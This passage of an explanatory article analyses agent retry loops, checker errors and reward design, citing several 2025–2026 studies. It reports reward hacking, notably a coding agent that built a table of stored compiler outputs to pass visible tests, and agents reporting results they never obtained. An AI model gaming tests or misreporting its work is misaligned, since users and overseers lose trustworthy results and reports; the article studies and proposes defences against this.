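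Dantas and colleagues report 90,000 trials, all of which finished, with averages very close to 4/δ. A program simulated the trials in a tenth of a second by drawing random numbers from the distribution that the theorem assumes, without using a language model. The trials therefore confirm the arithmetic but not the assumptions, and the paper leaves tests with real models to future work.

One doubtful assumption is that a failure never sends the loop back to an earlier stage. If the solver rejects a program because the code from the first stage is wrong, repeating the last stage will not help. If every failure sent the loop back to the first stage, the mean number of attempts for δ = 0.5 would be 30 instead of 8.

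The assumption that δ is constant is also doubtful. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, tested GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 calculations with large numbers and found that its error rate varied sharply from one point in a chain to another. An average error rate can still be good enough for planning. Using an average of 4.9% per step, they predicted that a run with a check after every four steps would use the equivalent of 24.4 model calls, and they measured 24.2.

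### Tasks that never succeed

The bound depends most heavily on δ being above 0. Suppose that δ is 0.5 for 95% of an agent's tasks and 0 for the other 5%, perhaps because those tasks require a file that no longer exists. The mean number of attempts over all tasks is then

0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × ∞ = ∞.

A developer could easily miss this. Over all tasks, 47.5% of attempts at the first stage succeed the first time, and 4/0.475 suggests a reassuring mean of 8.4. A limit on attempts makes the mean finite, but the limit then determines much of the cost:

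| Limit on attempts | Mean attempts per task | Share spent on impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.6 | 12% |
| 100 | 12.6 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 57.6 | 87% |
| None | Infinite | – |

The mean number of attempts can be infinite even if every task can be solved. Suppose a loop has a single stage and the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. On average, a fraction 1/(k + 1) of the tasks remains unsolved after k attempts. The mean number of attempts is the sum of these fractions, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which is infinite.

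Real success rates can have a similar shape. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) studied repeated attempts at mathematical problems and at jailbreaks, prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. For any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over problems, that chance usually shrinks much more slowly, as a power law, because some problems have tiny success rates.

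*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) pooled the attempts of all the agents on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and found that at least one attempt succeeded on 98.9% of the tasks. On the other tasks, δ may be 0 or very small, and no finite number of failures can distinguish the two cases.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Yoko Li (2026) deliberately gave a coding agent an impossible goal, to raise a web page's performance score to 100 when an artificial delay limited it to about 89. The agent raised the score from 26 to 89 with the first $1.40, then spent another $2.84 without improving it. After about five attempts, it correctly reported that the goal was impossible, but the checker model sent it back 14 times. Developers should therefore give a loop separate exits for "accepted", "impossible" and "out of rounds". Otherwise the loop either wastes money or presents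 a rejected result as if it were finished.

### When the checker makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the checker accepts only correct results. Zhao, Guo and colleagues also derive what happens if it makes mistakes. Suppose that it accepts 10% of wrong results and rejects 10% of correct ones. If a fraction c of the model's attempts are correct, then each attempt leads to a correct accepted result with probability 0.9c and to a wrong one with probability 0.1(1 − c). This gives:

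| Attempts that are correct | Mean attempts until acceptance | Accepted results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 10% |
| 5% | 7.1 | 68% |
| 0% | 10 | 100% |

In the last row, the loop no longer runs forever on an impossible task. It finishes after ten attempts on average, always with a wrong result. The checker's mistakes make the second claim true for every task and the third claim false for the hardest ones. A loop may therefore always finish only because its checker accepts some wrong results.

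Requiring two acceptances would reduce the 68% to 19%, but only if the two checks make their mistakes independently. Running the same tests twice repeats the same mistakes. The formula also assumes the checker is equally likely to accept any wrong result. An agent that revises its work after each rejection violates this assumption, because the checker's responses lead the agent towards whatever the checker accepts.

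### A compiler that memorised its tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far coding agents drift from their task in this way, using 30 programming tasks that range from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. For each task, the agent receives a description and visible tests, most of which cover a single feature. Hidden tests combine the same features, as a real user would.

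One task was to write a compiler for the C programming language. OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a table. The 2,900-line program Codex wrote recognises a test program, looks up its output and produces code that prints it. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent chose the table instead because it scored higher on the visible tests. The loop made excellent progress as measured by the number of visible tests still failing, and it almost reached its target. But a program can reach that target without being a compiler, just as an incorrect program can satisfy a vacuous specification.

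Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and the features did not work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, partly because its code for grouping data couldn't use columns that its code for joining tables produced. *SpecBench* counts the whole difference between the two scores as "reward hacking". The label fits the table of stored outputs, but the database has an ordinary design flaw that the visible tests did not reveal.

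Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and in several set-ups they widened it. Stronger models had smaller but still nonzero gaps. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues also added visible tests that combine features, which reduced the gap for a database task from 35 percentage points to 9 but increased it by 25 points for the C compiler. Hidden tests stop being a better measure of success once the loop uses their results to choose between programs, because an agent can then converge on them too.

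### Evidence before stopping

An agent can also stop too early by reporting results that it never obtained. *Evidence-Carrying Termination*, which Jason Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, proposes, lets an agent finish only if it can show where each part of its answer came from. The method uses three records:

- **The contract** lists the values that the answer must contain, the people, places or dates they concern, and the calculations the agent may use. The agent cannot change it.
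- **The ledger** contains a receipt for every tool call, with its result and whether it succeeded.
- **The certificate** is the agent's own proposal. For each value, it names the receipts and the calculation that support it.

Suppose a user asks how much more one shop sold than another in March. The receipts show sales of 120 and 95. The certificate gives the answer 25, cites both receipts and names the calculation "difference". An ordinary program checks that the contract's required value is present, that both receipts exist and record successful calls, and that they concern the right shops and month. It then repeats the subtraction. If a receipt is from April or the answer is 35, the program returns the reason for rejecting the certificate and the agent has to continue.

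The loop therefore reports "complete" only if every required value follows from the receipts by a permitted calculation. This is a safety property, and it holds by construction.

Jason Liu first tested the program on records of 48 synthetic tasks, such as looking up a value, ranking items or comparing two dates. The tests covered eight kinds of fault, including a missing value, a wrong date and a nonexistent receipt. The program accepted none of the answers in the 288 faulty records held out for the final test, while a comparison program accepted 252. Liu acknowledges that the chosen faults closely match the program's checks, so the result is weak evidence about other faults.

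In a second test, a language model continued a partly finished task and could make further tool calls. Half of the runs began with all the necessary evidence. In the 66 that did not, Evidence-Carrying Termination never stopped with an unsupported answer, while the comparison controller did so 40 times and a language model that had read the whole record did so 18 times.

An agent must complete its task as well as avoid unsupported answers. Evidence-Carrying Termination completed 97 of 132 runs with a supported answer, compared with 92 for the controller. Both completed all 66 runs that began with the evidence in place. Of the other 66, Evidence-Carrying Termination therefore completed 31 and left 35 unfinished, while the controller completed 26 properly and stopped too early in 40. Evidence-Carrying Termination, the stricter method, also used about 4,650 more tokens per run.

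Jason Liu does not claim that a certified answer is true. The ledger may contain a false reading, and the contract may leave out something the user needs. For example, the memorised compiler's receipts would correctly record that it passed 97% of the visible tests, so the agent could stop if the contract required only 95% on those tests.

### Progress as a training reward

Developers can also use a progress signal as the reward in reinforcement learning, but the agent can then learn any bad behavior that the signal mistakenly rewards. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies this with an agent that controls a simulated power grid. Some lines are overloaded at the start, and the agent usually needs several actions to relieve them all.

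Before each action takes effect, a simulator tries it on a copy of the grid. SiLR permits the action only if no new line becomes overloaded and no existing overload grows by more than about 5%. Checking only the total overload would be simpler, but it could permit an action that makes one line much worse. For example, if two lines are each overloaded by 10 units and an action changes the overloads to 19 and 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 19.1. SiLR's rule led to full recovery in all 21 runs, and the best rule based on the total did so in 9. A rule that permitted only actions that cleared every overload at once never led to full recovery, because no single action could clear them all.

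Zhou and colleagues then turned the same measurements into a reward. The agent earns more for clearing a line completely than for partly relieving it, and loses points if any remaining overload gets worse. Several features make this reward hard to exploit:

- The simulator calculates the reward, so the model cannot raise it by describing its work favourably.
- Doing nothing earns about 0, minus a small charge for each step. If every permitted action earned a flat 0.5 points, eight useless actions would earn 4.0, compared with 1.5 for solving the problem in three.
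- Causing damage in order to repair it does not pay. If a single line is overloaded, raising its overload from 10 to 10.5 costs 0.015 points and lowering it again earns 0.014, before the charge for the two steps. During training, SiLR's rule also stops the agent from creating a new overload so that it can clear it later.

To find out what the model had learned, Zhou and colleagues removed the rule after training and let the model act alone. On the nine hardest training scenarios, it recovered the grid in 84.4% of runs, up from 77.8% before training. Training with a reward for the number of lines cleared instead lowered the rate to 66.7%, and training with a reward based only on the verifier's verdict lowered it to 73.3%. Each reward was tested in only 45 runs, so the improvement over the untrained model could be due to chance. On 15 new scenarios, however, the trained model recovered the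 grid in 14 and the untrained model in 9.

The signal is not a complete progress measure. An agent can follow SiLR's rule and still stall forever, because the rule permits actions that change nothing. The 5% tolerance can also compound, so an overload could grow by almost half over eight steps even though each step passes the check. The reward discourages both behaviours but does not rule out either. It also covers only what the simulator measures. If the simulator omits wear on the grid's switches, for example, the model can earn full reward while wearing them out.
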